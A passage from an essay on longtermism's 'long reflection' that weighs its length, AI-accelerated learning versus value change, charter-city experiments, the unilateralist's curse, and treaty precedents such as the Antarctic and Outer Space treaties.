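Both objections weaken as the reflection gets shorter, and the proposed length has shrunk since 2018, when MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years or more. By 2024, Aldred knew of unpublished discussions in which people seriously considered a reflection lasting only weeks, with many very fast AI systems doing most of the thinking. In the viatopia essay for Forethought, MacAskill wrote that the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time", and he thought it unwise to build a long duration into the idea.

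The reasoning is easiest to see if one counts total thought instead of calendar time. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 100 trillion years of thinking. A trillion AI systems, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do as much in one year.

A shorter reflection restricts people less, even if it stops far more than the minimal version would. The table shows how much growth people would miss by halting the economy completely, both at roughly today's growth rate and at a much faster rate that advanced AI might bring.

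| Length of a complete halt | Growth missed at 3% a year | Growth missed at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| One year | 3% | 30% |
| Ten years | 34% | about 1,280% (a 14-fold increase) |

A month without growth is a small sacrifice at either rate. It also binds only people who are alive to debate it, whereas a 200-year pause binds about eight generations and has to survive forty or fifty elections in every democracy.

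The right-hand column shows why counting only calendar time is misleading. If AI speeds up the economy as well as the reflection, a one-month halt forgoes as much growth as a nine-month halt would today, and the 369-fold increase that worries Goldstein and Salib arrives in about 23 years. A brief reflection is less restrictive only if AI speeds up reflection at least as much as it speeds up everything else.

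### Learning and becoming

Torges argued in November 2026 that it will not, because "reflection" covers two activities and AI can greatly speed up only one of them. The first, learning, means forming more accurate beliefs about facts, including mathematical ones. The second, becoming, means changing what one values and how one decides.

AI systems could learn a great deal very quickly because they can produce evidence and arguments in parallel. People would still have to decide how far to rely on the results. They could defer to the systems at once or take the time to understand the results themselves, which would be slower but still faster than learning is today. Torges expects heavy deference to become normal, because the systems would keep being right and people who deferred quickly would do better. Most people already rely on experts in this way.

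Torges argues that becoming is different because at least some questions about what to value have no answer to discover. Suppose an AI system scans a man's brain and runs a huge number of simulations to learn what a wiser version of him would want. It could simulate him after years of study, meditation or family life, and these versions might disagree. He would then have to choose between them, because no procedure has a special claim to be the right one. Torges takes this point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written on the limits of such idealised values.

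Torges thinks there is a worse difficulty even where the simulations agree. The system might report that with more reflection the man would come to value filling the world with a particular crystalline structure. He does not value it now, and the report gives him no reason to start. Or it might report that if he became a more whole person, he would see that his desire for revenge was getting in the way of a good life. He may believe this and still want revenge. Torges thinks people change their values only through "engagement, experience, and practice", at the pace of a human life, and that hearing where this would lead is no substitute.

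Predicting the man's choice does not solve this problem. If the system tells him that he will reflect and then choose X, the prediction has to stay true after he hears it. Either he would have chosen X anyway, or the prediction makes him choose it, in which case the system has decided for him. He could hand the decision to an AI system, but to choose which one, he would have to answer the question he started with. One system would build the crystals he might come to value, another would follow the moral facts whether he liked them or not, and a third would carry out the wishes he has today.

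The argument can still apply if moral facts exist, because a person can know what is right and not care enough to do it. Torges grants that AI systems could greatly speed up the discovery of such facts, if people are interested. But on most accounts, caring takes either a deep grasp of the moral facts or a virtuous character, and people have to take part in acquiring either, which they might refuse to do. In one of Torges's imagined reports, the moral truth requires replacing everything a person holds dear with supercomputers that run quadrillions of blissful minds. Many people who heard this would want nothing to do with the moral truth.

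However a reflection's time is divided between learning and becoming, the time for becoming sets a minimum length that faster AI cannot lower. As an invented example, suppose a reflection would take 10,000 years without AI, with 9,900 spent on learning and 100 on becoming. If AI makes learning a thousand times faster, learning takes about 10 years and the whole reflection about 110. If AI makes learning a million times faster, the reflection still takes just over 100 years.

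Torges does give AI a role in how people change, as something like a mentor, coach or friend who can encourage and warn them but cannot change for them. For the same reason, he regards the length of the reflection as a choice, since people can hand everything over to AI in an afternoon or go through the change themselves over decades. MacAskill allows for a similar range in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, from months if people defer to AI advisers to thousands of years if they want to do all the reflecting themselves.

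### What a slower reflection costs the defender

Torges probably underestimates what a quick reflection could do. Many of the moral errors that make people want a long reflection rested partly on false factual beliefs. Better information would have removed some of the support for Aristotle's defence of slavery and Kant's ranking of races, and AI could supply that kind of information quickly. Such information might not have been enough, since slaveholders had strong reasons to ignore it.

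Predictions may also be more useful than Torges suggests for deciding whether to hold back. The man who wants revenge still wants it after hearing that he will regret it in ten years, but he now has a reason to wait. People sometimes act on such reasons, as when they save for old age, though they do not yet have the wishes they will have then. So AI systems might persuade people within weeks to put off an irreversible act, but persuading them to go ahead with something they now find pointless or abhorrent would take much longer. This difference helps the minimal version, which mostly involves asking people to wait.

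People might also be able to live through a long reflection in much less calendar time. If they could move their minds onto computers and run a thousand times faster, they could live through fifty years in about 18 days. They would be going through the change themselves, so Torges's complaint about simulations would not obviously apply. But people might be unable to undo a wholesale move onto computers, so a cautious society would want to think about it for some time first.

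Without such a technology, people who want to change their own values before acting should expect the reflection to take decades. A reflection of a few months would leave them two options. They could learn more and then act on roughly their current values, which would be worth doing but would not correct moral errors that don't depend on factual ones. Or they could defer to an AI system's conclusions about value, which MacAskill called reckless in 2018.

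Decades are still far less than 10,000 years. British campaigners founded their society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, 46 years later. Delaying a short list of acts for about that long would sacrifice fairly little. If output grew 3% a year, it would almost quadruple in the meantime. Goldstein and Salib point out that every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. But a fifty-year delay would lose only about one part in 100 million of the volume that ships could ever reach.

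Waiting would be harder to sustain for decisions about AI. MacAskill believes that the transition to superintelligence is already beginning and that people will have to make enormously important decisions during it. If those decisions come within a few years, nobody will have had time to become wiser in Torges's sense. To allow that time, the defender would need a decades-long hold on irrevocable transfers of control while the systems kept improving, and would lose the advantage of asking governments for only a month or two.

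Torges's argument therefore counts against shortening the reflection to make it liberal, and gives some support to restricting very little instead. If people change their values through experience and practice, they need a world in which they can work, travel, raise children and try new ways of living, and a static world would give them less to learn from. They would also never all be ready at the same time, since someone born in the last year of a fifty-year reflection would have had only a year of it.

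## Spreading reflection across many communities

If people learn what to value partly by living, they need different ways of living to learn from. Some defenders would therefore spread the reflection over many communities, which would try out different laws and customs and argue about the results. The best-known version is the morally exploratory world in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

### What a morally exploratory world contains

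MacAskill's book presents the long reflection only "as an ideal", in a passage quoted in Hanson's 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill doubts that it will happen, so he offers the morally exploratory world as a way to get close to it. Such a world needs less coordination, because nobody has to halt anything or agree on a starting date. A single country could begin by chartering one experimental city or letting in more migrants.

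A charter city is a city with its own laws inside a larger country. Most people who promote charter cities want freer markets, but MacAskill doesn't think the cities have to be tied to that goal. In a passage that Matt Johnson quotes in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022), MacAskill imagines Marxist, environmentalist and "anarchist communitarian" cities, which would let people test which system produces the best society. He would like cultures to vary too. A Happier World, which made a video series about MacAskill's book, adds that a city can try a policy without making it hard to reverse.

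Because variety alone would not improve anything, MacAskill relies on free speech to let better ideas spread, along with migration and limits on any one culture's power. He thinks an entirely hands-off policy would fail because ideologies whose followers built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their rivals would end up suppressing all the others. People therefore have to lock in a few institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in later, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

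One such institution might be the population cap, which MacAskill compares to antitrust law. Larks objects in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that antitrust law in the United States and the European Union forbids unfair methods but lets a firm hold a monopoly it gained through better technology or greater efficiency. A rule on that model would stop a society from gaining people through slavery but allow it to grow through births and immigration. Larks means this as a criticism, but a defender would do well to adopt such a rule, since nobody would have to limit births or deport anyone. The drawback is that one society could still come to dominate the world by fair means.

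### Mill's experiments and Nozick's framework

Reason reports that MacAskill likens his proposal to an argument by the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that as long as people are imperfect, they gain from different opinions and from "experiments of living", in which people try unusual ways of life at their own risk. He thought even people who live conventionally can learn from watching these experiments. Mill credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths" and feared that growing uniformity would end it.

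Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a closer model for the charter cities. Nozick thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them, so his framework lets people found, join and leave communities but not force their own vision on anyone else. A community can be as strict as its members like. People filter out bad communities by leaving, so nobody has to design the best society. The state does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud and enforcing contracts.

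MacAskill himself makes the comparison with Mill, but the connection between Nozick and the long reflection is a reconstruction, and the fit is imperfect. Nozick's communities succeed if each one suits the people who live in it, even if none learns from the others. The long reflection requires communities to learn from each other, since people may one day use the results to decide what to do with the galaxy. Mill's experiments serve that purpose better because he cared about what everyone else could learn from them.

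### How better practices could spread

The process starts with communities that differ on things that matter. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period more than 2,000 years ago when Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and others competed for influence in China. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) points out that MacAskill's book elsewhere describes today's world in terms of "homogeneity" and a "single global culture". Schliesser adds that the same era is also called the Warring States period. No empire ruled all the thinkers, and the Italian Renaissance had a similar mix of rival states, wars and new ideas.

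Schliesser does not think variety requires war, and mentions free speech and a lack of uniform schooling as other possible sources. He criticizes MacAskill for showing no interest in the institutions that create and sustain variety. This is a gap, because communities that trade, intermarry and watch the same films tend to grow alike.

At least one community also has to follow the better practice for the others to learn it by comparison. Ancient Greek cities disagreed about who should rule and how to raise children, but they all practiced slavery, so nobody could have learned that it was wrong by comparing Athens with Sparta.

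People then have to see how life goes in each community. Popper and Hänni (2023) argue in *Moral Experiments* that acting can often give people moral information they could not get otherwise, and that this information is worth a higher risk of acting wrongly. The usual example of a social trial is Shenzhen, where China set up a zone with freer markets in 1979. Average income there grew by a factor of 200 over 40 years, or about 14% a year, and the trial inspired reforms across the country. But income is easy to measure, and nearly everyone wants more of it. If a city tested a new way of raising children, the results would take decades to appear, and people would judge them by different standards.

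Comparing communities might not reveal some harms. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that much past progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. People may also one day design digital minds that never complain about servitude. A city could look happy to every visitor while it mistreated beings like these. Comparing communities favours better values only if residents can speak honestly and somebody looks out for those who cannot speak for themselves.

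Next, people argue and move between communities. MacAskill told Patel that moral arguments do influence what people believe, but he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". Migration is a stronger signal, since moving is much harder than voicing an opinion. But MacAskill claims only that it is some evidence of which society is better for the people who move. Many Europeans moved to colonial Virginia to improve their lives, but this was no evidence that Virginians were right to keep slaves.

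Larks adds that a society can be pleasant because it lives off another. Suppose one country raises many children, and a slightly happier neighbour raises none but takes in the first country's emigrants. Judging the two by migration would make the neighbour look better, even though it could not exist without the first country.

Finally, some practices spread, and at this stage people can most easily mistake strength for merit. A Happier World recounts how the Hundred Schools ended. In 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered China under the influence of Legalism, which favoured heavy punishments and a powerful military. Qin took strong measures against competing schools, so Legalism prevailed by force rather than by argument. The dynasty fell 15 years later, and Confucianism became the new popular ideology.

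The recent spread of liberal values is harder to interpret, and Forethought offers several explanations that do not depend on those values being right. History could have gone differently if another country had industrialised first or won the Second World War, liberal societies may do better economically, and countries may conform to keep the peace and trade more easily. As an example of conformity, Forethought cites the Mormon Church, whose president reported a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

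Three decades earlier, Mill had disapproved of Mormon polygamy but opposed suppressing it by force, provided the Mormons let dissatisfied members leave. A morally exploratory world would have to follow his advice much more often than governments have. Practices would have to spread mainly because people who had seen the alternatives preferred them, and much less through conquest and outside pressure than in the past.

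### Why communities should judge separately

Suppose 101 communities face a moral question that has a right answer, and each one judges it correctly 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right only 60% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, described this effect. The communities don't need to hold a vote to benefit from it, because anyone who looks at the 101 answers can treat the majority answer as evidence.

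Real communities would fall somewhere between these extremes.

| How the 101 communities judge | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | about 98% |
| They form 11 blocs of similar size, and each bloc copies its own source | about 75% |
| They form 5 blocs of similar size, and each bloc copies its own source | about 68% |
| They judge in turn, and the rest copy as soon as one answer leads by two | about 69% |
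| They all copy one source | 60% |

The fourth row is awkward for MacAskill, who wants successful practices to spread. If communities copy whatever seems to be winning, the first four or so will usually determine what the other 97 do, and those 97 will add no information. Communities would do better to stick with their own trials until they have results, and only then compare them. Fast worldwide communication makes this harder, since people can copy a promising idea long before anyone knows how it turned out.

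Blind spots that all communities share do as much harm as copying. Suppose each community is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of questions, but a shared human bias lowers this to 30% on the rest. Each community is still right 60% of the time overall, and none copies another. But the majority is almost always right about the first group of questions and almost always wrong about the second, so it is right only about 75% of the time. Slavery in the ancient world was probably a question of the second kind, and the treatment of animals may be one today. Adding more communities with the same bias would only make a wrong majority look more convincing.

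The calculation also assumes that moral questions have right answers. If they do not, agreement among most communities is not evidence of anything beyond the agreement itself, though people could still learn from the communities what it is like to live by different values.

### The case against charter cities

In Quillette, Johnson mainly objects that charter cities are hard to reconcile with democracy. He doubts that so many different systems would emerge if people could choose, and asks who would vote to live in an anarchist experiment. He also thinks culture arises from the bottom up, so nobody can manage and test a "diversity of cultures" from the top down.

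This is a strong objection to a city whose planners impose a system on people who already live there. It is weaker against a city that people choose to join, because a few thousand willing anarchists could found one with only a national parliament's permission, without persuading most other citizens to live there. But the founders' children would not have chosen to join, and neither would anyone who already lived on the site. Shenzhen is a poor model for a voluntary city, since a one-party state chose both the place and the rules.

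Johnson also sees little need for new trials when political scientists can study present and past societies. He asks whether anyone really needs to give Marxism another try. The record is a good guide to which trials are worth running, but countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused which result, and many have copied one another's institutions. The record also doesn't cover what nobody has tried. MacAskill told Patel that he would love to see a city test Hanson's proposal that citizens vote on goals while prediction markets determine the policies, although he thought it probably would not work.

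Discussing Shenzhen, Johnson argues that China's success came from familiar market reforms, which had similar effects in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. That seems right, and it suggests that a charter city may be most useful for showing a skeptical government that a known policy works in its own country. This is worth doing, but it falls well short of discovering new moral truths.

Finally, Johnson worries about variety itself. He thinks the most pressing threat to democracies is "value Balkanization", in which citizens no longer agree on basics such as accepting an election result, and he would like democracy to be more entrenched. The lock-in paradox already requires some entrenchment, because communities that settle their differences by argument and migration have to agree at least on free speech, free movement and not attacking one another. Johnson would surely add democracy to that list,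 whereas MacAskill, who suggests cities for almost every social structure, seems to leave the question open.

### When stronger values win

Competition between communities might reward power instead of goodness. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the fear that if power wins, anyone who gives up some goodness for more power becomes more likely to win. He says people fear losing goods such as beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and adequate reflection on what is good.

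Carlsmith separates two problems that need different remedies. In an arms race, both sides would be better off with fewer weapons, so both have a reason to make a deal, even if they find it hard to trust each other. The harder problem arises if good values put those who hold them at a built-in disadvantage. They would have no such disadvantage under the strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this assumption, someone who wants to fill the world with happiness can gather resources in the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two need to differ only in what they finally do with those resources.

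The assumption could fail against what Carlsmith calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse, and might fall behind. Others also couldn't reach an agreement with the locusts to slow down, because the locusts want only speed.

Carlsmith's less exotic examples apply more directly to communities. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, whatever their merits, and people who refuse to lie or steal may lose to less scrupulous rivals. An agent may also gain an advantage by never asking whether its methods are cruel, even if the answer would horrify it. So a community that reflects before acting could lose to one that does not. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have done well for about a hundred years, but he thinks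 this is too little evidence to show which political systems are most competitive.

Economic growth could have the same effect even if nobody behaved badly. MacAskill asked Patel to imagine thousands of societies of which only one is growing, and said that in the long run this one "becomes the whole economy". Suppose there are 1,000 equal societies, and one grows by 2% a year while the others stand still. It would match the other 999 combined after about 350 years and make up 99% of the world economy after about 580. If the others grew by 1% a year, the faster-growing society would still match them after about 700 years. These differences would hardly matter during a reflection lasting a few months, but they could decide which society's values prevail if it lasted a thousand years.

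In his book, MacAskill acknowledges that faster growth and higher fertility do not make a society morally superior, and he calls reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion the most important ways to improve moral views. Readers can then see which forces to favour, but this alone does not weaken the influence of growth and fertility.

A better reply is that a small community can keep its values as long as nobody can conquer it or buy it out. A society with one thousandth of the world's output can still raise its children as it likes and publish its arguments. Its survival depends on whether defending a community takes fewer resources than attacking it. Some people have told Carlsmith they are confident defence will have the advantage in space, and he finds their confidence surprising. Even if it survived, a small community would have little influence on what the rest of humanity did with the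 galaxy.

The other reply, which Carlsmith describes as the classic answer, is to restrict the kinds of competition that good values would lose. Hanson thinks this would make matters worse. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he grants that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they will converge much faster if central organisations gain the power to regulate competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in moral change so far, so he thinks the world would risk faster convergence for a weak benefit. A defender therefore needs limits on competition that do not depend on a central regulator.

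### The right to leave

Migration works as a test only if people can realistically move. Someone who emigrates may have to give up their job, house, language and the company of most of their relatives. According to the United Nations, fewer than 4% of the world's people lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Most people who would be better off elsewhere never leave, so a society can be much worse than its neighbours and still keep most of its people.

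Larks points out that population caps would make this worse. If the most attractive country reached its cap, nobody else could move there, and people might rush to get in beforehand, as depositors do in a bank run. The antitrust-style rule avoids this problem because it does not limit immigration. Charter cities help too, since people can usually move between cities in one country without getting a visa or learning a new language. The threat of leaving can also have an effect when few people carry it out, because a city that loses even a tenth of its doctors has a good reason to find out why.

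A harder problem is that some communities would forbid their members to reflect. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that promoting open-minded and morally exploratory values is not enough if one shows little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree about ends and means. Many strict religious communities would disagree in this way. They do not see their way of life as an experiment, and they would not want to revise it based on how other towns were doing.

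Closed communities are also poor evidence, because outsiders learn little from a lack of complaints when members aren't allowed to complain. But forcing these communities to open up would reduce the variety that the reflection depends on, and they may preserve something valuable that everyone else has dropped.

Mill and Nozick both rely on the right to leave, which works fairly well for adults who joined by choice but much less well for children. To address this, Nozick said that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives in the world. The US Supreme Court faced a version of the problem in 1972, when it sided with Amish parents who had refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because the decision might hold back a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut, and no one had asked the child.

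The right to leave also limits how fast a closed community can grow. Suppose a group starts with 1% of the population and raises three children per couple while everyone else raises two. If all the children stay, the group becomes a majority in about 12 generations. If a third of each generation leaves, it does not grow at all. So the groups that gain most from high fertility also have the strongest reason to stop members from leaving, and a community could spread across the world largely because it was good at this.

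A defender could respond that communities should be allowed to restrict almost anything among consenting adults, as long as everyone is guaranteed the ability to leave and every child is guaranteed to learn that other places exist. Even these guarantees would change some communities a great deal, and someone would have to enforce them inside communities that did not want them.

### A faster reflection run by many organisations

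A forum proposal, *An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a “Hasty Reflection”*, spreads the reflection over institutions instead of cities. It argues that the usual plan creates a conflict, because people are supposed to put off irreversible decisions until the reflection produces a consensus, but also to put off the reflection until they are safe. Economic and political pressures may force the decisions on them before then. The proposal therefore favors starting early, while accepting that this could take some resources away from safety.

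The author thinks people might leave the solar system within a millennium, or even a few centuries. Messages between settlements, limited by the speed of light, would then be too slow for an efficient conversation. The author thinks people have to solve ethics and coordination, and firmly establish the solution in civilisation, before that happens. Since this could take more than a thousand years, it is already fairly urgent, though probably less so than making AI safe.

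Several kinds of organisation would share the work. Some would improve the incentives in academia, and others would give researchers an alternative to it, funded by prizes and by markets that reward good results. Another group would build coalitions with political parties and the media. Others would plan the strategy and coordinate the rest, and one would look for a way to communicate faster than light, which known physics appears to rule out. The author thinks parts of effective altruism already form an early version of this.

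The proposal has the practical advantage that charities could begin without anyone's permission and without stopping anyone from doing anything. But it spreads out the work more than the judgement, because organisations that grew out of one movement and answered to one set of coordinators would probably share many assumptions, and so would count as only one or two blocs in the table above, however many of them there were. The proposal also comes closer to a final verdict than MacAskill's book does, because it aims to install a solution before people scatter.

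*For A Deep Reflection* (2026) defends another fast version, in which AI does much of the thinking in a few years. This version leaves less room for decentralisation, since it would not let "the accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors" transform the universe. One commenter replied that each step in a long chain of reasoning may be wrong, so people who think for too long without trying anything are likely to reach wrong conclusions, including about morality. They preferred to reflect while expanding into space.

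### Reflection among separated settlements

Andrew Kao, a researcher on political economy and AI, suggested in a short forum post that space travel would be a natural setting for the long reflection. Travellers could spend thousands or millions of years in transit, with limited resources and the freedom to restructure their society. Kao thinks this would encourage moral progress and protect humanity by spreading it out.

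Settlements around different stars would form their judgements more independently than communities on Earth can. *What We Owe the Future* compares the galaxy to an archipelago and says that people who spread through it "will again be separated". After a few thousand years apart, agreement between them would be hard to explain as copying. At first, though, they would all have values from the same planet, and perhaps from the few countries that could afford the ships.

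Distance would also stop the other steps of the process from working. News could take centuries to travel between settlements, and hardly anyone could move between them. Each settlement might learn a lot from its own experience, but settlements with bad practices would not lose members to those with better ones.

Kao considers the objection that people ought to reflect on settling space before they set out. He answers that travellers who decided against it could turn back or, in the worst case, destroy themselves. But a ship that carries only enough fuel to slow down at its destination could stop in empty space and not get home. To return, it would have to speed up and slow down again, and each extra change of speed multiplies the fuel it has to carry from the start. Self-destruction would mean killing everyone aboard who disagreed. Neither choice would stop any other ship, so one crew could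 still decide the matter for everybody.

The variant therefore conflicts with the minimal version, which puts off journeys to other stars. Settlements inside the solar system would avoid most of the conflict. A message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune, so people could still argue with one another every day. With better ships than today's, they could move between settlements within months or years. Such settlements would be less independent than ones around other stars, but people could learn from their mistakes in time to correct them.

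## Enforcing a few limits without a world government

Communities can learn from one another's mistakes only if those mistakes leave everyone else free to choose differently. A settlement that adopts a bad school system harms its own children, but one that sends self-copying machines to other stars, or gives an AI system irrevocable control of its weapons, makes a choice for everybody. Even a widely distributed reflection therefore needs a few limits that apply to every community.

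### One community in a hundred

Suppose there are 100 communities, and each has an independent 1% chance per century of taking a forbidden act that nobody could undo without unacceptable losses. The chance that none does so in a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over ten centuries, it falls to about one in 23,000. For a 90% chance of getting through one century, each community would have to cut its risk to about 0.1%.

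Agents acting alone can cause harm even when none of them is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of an act, with random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each agent independently has a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic agent decides for the rest, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

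In their model, each agent has about a 16% chance of approving an act whose value is as far below zero as a typical error is large. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is 58%. An act would have to be more than twice as bad for each agent's chance of approving it to fall to 1%, and even then, the chance that at least one of 100 communities would do it is 63%.

This is awkward for distributed reflection, because independent judgement makes the majority of many communities reliable. If the 100 communities formed ten blocs that each acted as one, the chance that nobody took the forbidden act would rise from 37% to 90%. A defender who wants independent judgement therefore has to separate what communities think from what they do. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". A community could keep arguing that people should settle the galaxy at once,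 as long as it did not launch ships.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The objection is a good reason to keep the list of limits short, but it has less force against the limits themselves, because people can answer a leaked document or a heretical book. They had much less success controlling the European rabbits that Thomas Austin brought to Australia in 1859. He imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

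### Safety measures that use up the options

Felix Stocker argued in 2020 that existential security would itself require irreversible decisions, and his argument applies directly to enforcement. The wiki entry *Long reflection* gives space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement as examples of what those decisions would concern, but people were supposed to leave such matters for the reflection. For example, governments might set up a permanent world inspectorate with access to every laboratory, to stop anyone from building a pandemic virus. That inspectorate would already be a large part of a world government before people felt safe enough to debate whether to have one.

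"Irreversible" here has to mean very hard to undo, since people could in principle dissolve an inspectorate. The argument then seems right about any plan that completes its safety work before starting to reflect. It is weaker against a plan that weighs each safety measure by the options it removes. Stockpiling vaccines and improving ventilation remove almost no options, so people could try such measures first and turn to a world inspectorate only if those measures failed, though Stocker's problem would then apply in full.

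A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum described the same difficulty as a paradox because keeping humanity's options open may require measures that risk value lock-in. The post added that people who think the enforcers have too much power may break the agreement, while people who think the enforcers have too little may try to disarm dangerous groups on their own. So there may be no level of enforcement that everybody accepts.

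Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world government could stop every community from committing a forbidden act but had a 10% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. That is much lower than the 63% chance of disaster with no limits. To show that a looser arrangement would do as well, a defender would have to prove that it cuts each community's risk about tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, without creating a similar danger of its own.

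Four looser arrangements are available, and a defender could combine them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can force whom to do what | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspection | The member states, often by consensus | Inspectors can enter sites; other states can impose sanctions | A state stays out, leaves or blocks new rules |
| Agreed moratorium | The people or states able to do the act | Nobody can force anyone, though colleagues and funders can shun those who break it | One of them, or a newcomer, goes ahead |
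| Liability and insurance | Legislatures, courts and insurers | Courts can make people pay for harm; regulators can close uninsured projects | The harm is more than anyone can pay, or nobody is left to sue |
| Federation with narrow powers | A common body, within limits its members set | Federal officers can stop listed acts inside any member state | The body enlarges its powers, or members secede |

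### What Antarctica shows

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. *The Antarctic Treaty* (UK Government, 1961) bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60 degrees south, as well as nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Each state with a vote can send observers into any station at any time. But the treaty creates no police force, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees.

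Article IV of the treaty would be especially useful to copy. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, some of the claims overlap, and other countries, including Japan, recognise none of them. Under the treaty, no country gives up its claim or accepts another's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. A similar rule for other star systems would leave open who should own them and remove the legal advantage of arriving first, but it could not remove the physical advantage, which matters more when the nearest rival is light years away.

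The ban on mining in Antarctica comes close to the minimal version of the reflection. States spent six years negotiating the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), which could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. By 1989 it was clear that this would not happen, and no state ever ratified it. In 1991 they adopted a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no time limit (Australian Antarctic Program, *The Madrid Protocol*), but governments can change it. According to the notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*, any change before 2048 needs the agreement of all the voting states, and they cannot lift the ban unless binding rules on mining are in force. Governments therefore banned mining and kept a way to permit it later, without having to agree on whether it would ever be right.

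The treaty has worked well for 65 years. Nobody has fought a war over Antarctica or set off a nuclear explosion there. The number of parties has grown from 12 to 58, of which 29 have a vote.

Its members have found it much harder to add protections. In November 2026, the commission that manages marine life around Antarctica failed for the tenth year in a row to agree on a new protected area (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). China and Russia have blocked such reserves for a decade, according to *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026). Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. If each of 29 states had an independent 5% chance of blocking a good measure, the measure would pass only 23% of the time.

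If states can change a list of limits only by consensus, the list is hard to weaken. For the long reflection, this would help protect a ban on permanent tyranny, but it would make it just as hard to add a limit when somebody discovers a new danger. Such a list can also fail to stop slow changes. The Japanese ministry reports that Antarctica had 6,000 to 7,000 tourists a year until the late 1990s and now has around 100,000, and governments are still discussing what to do about them.

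Closed meetings are another weakness, at least for a project that depends on open argument. Critics had long complained that the treaty's members negotiate in secret. In June 2026, the members released the minutes of their Hiroshima meeting within a month, possibly faster than ever before, according to *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026).

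Antarctica is also an easy case. Mining under kilometres of ice would be very expensive, and no country had a large population there that wanted to expand. States gave up little, so 65 years of compliance is weak evidence that they would obey a limit on something they badly wanted.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers some of the acts on the defender's list more directly. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and it bans military bases and national claims on the Moon and other celestial bodies. More than 110 countries have joined. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect satellites or rockets. No international body enforces the treaty, and any country can leave a year after giving notice.

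No country has claimed the Moon, and none is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In 2024, however, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

The treaty is vaguer about the issues that would matter most in a long reflection. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would break the treaty. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. The treaty also has no rule against leaving the solar system. For most of its history, hardly anyone could have made money by breaking it, so it will not be seriously tested until space mining or settlement becomes profitable.

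### Moratoria, damages and federations

People can agree on a moratorium much faster than on a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the work.

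That moratorium lasted less than a year, and it involved scientists from one profession who could expect to go back to their experiments. In a fifty-year moratorium, many scientists would retire before it ended, and younger ones would never have agreed to it. If each country decides for itself whether to have a moratorium, the country with the most favorable view of an act is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse affects governments instead of individuals.

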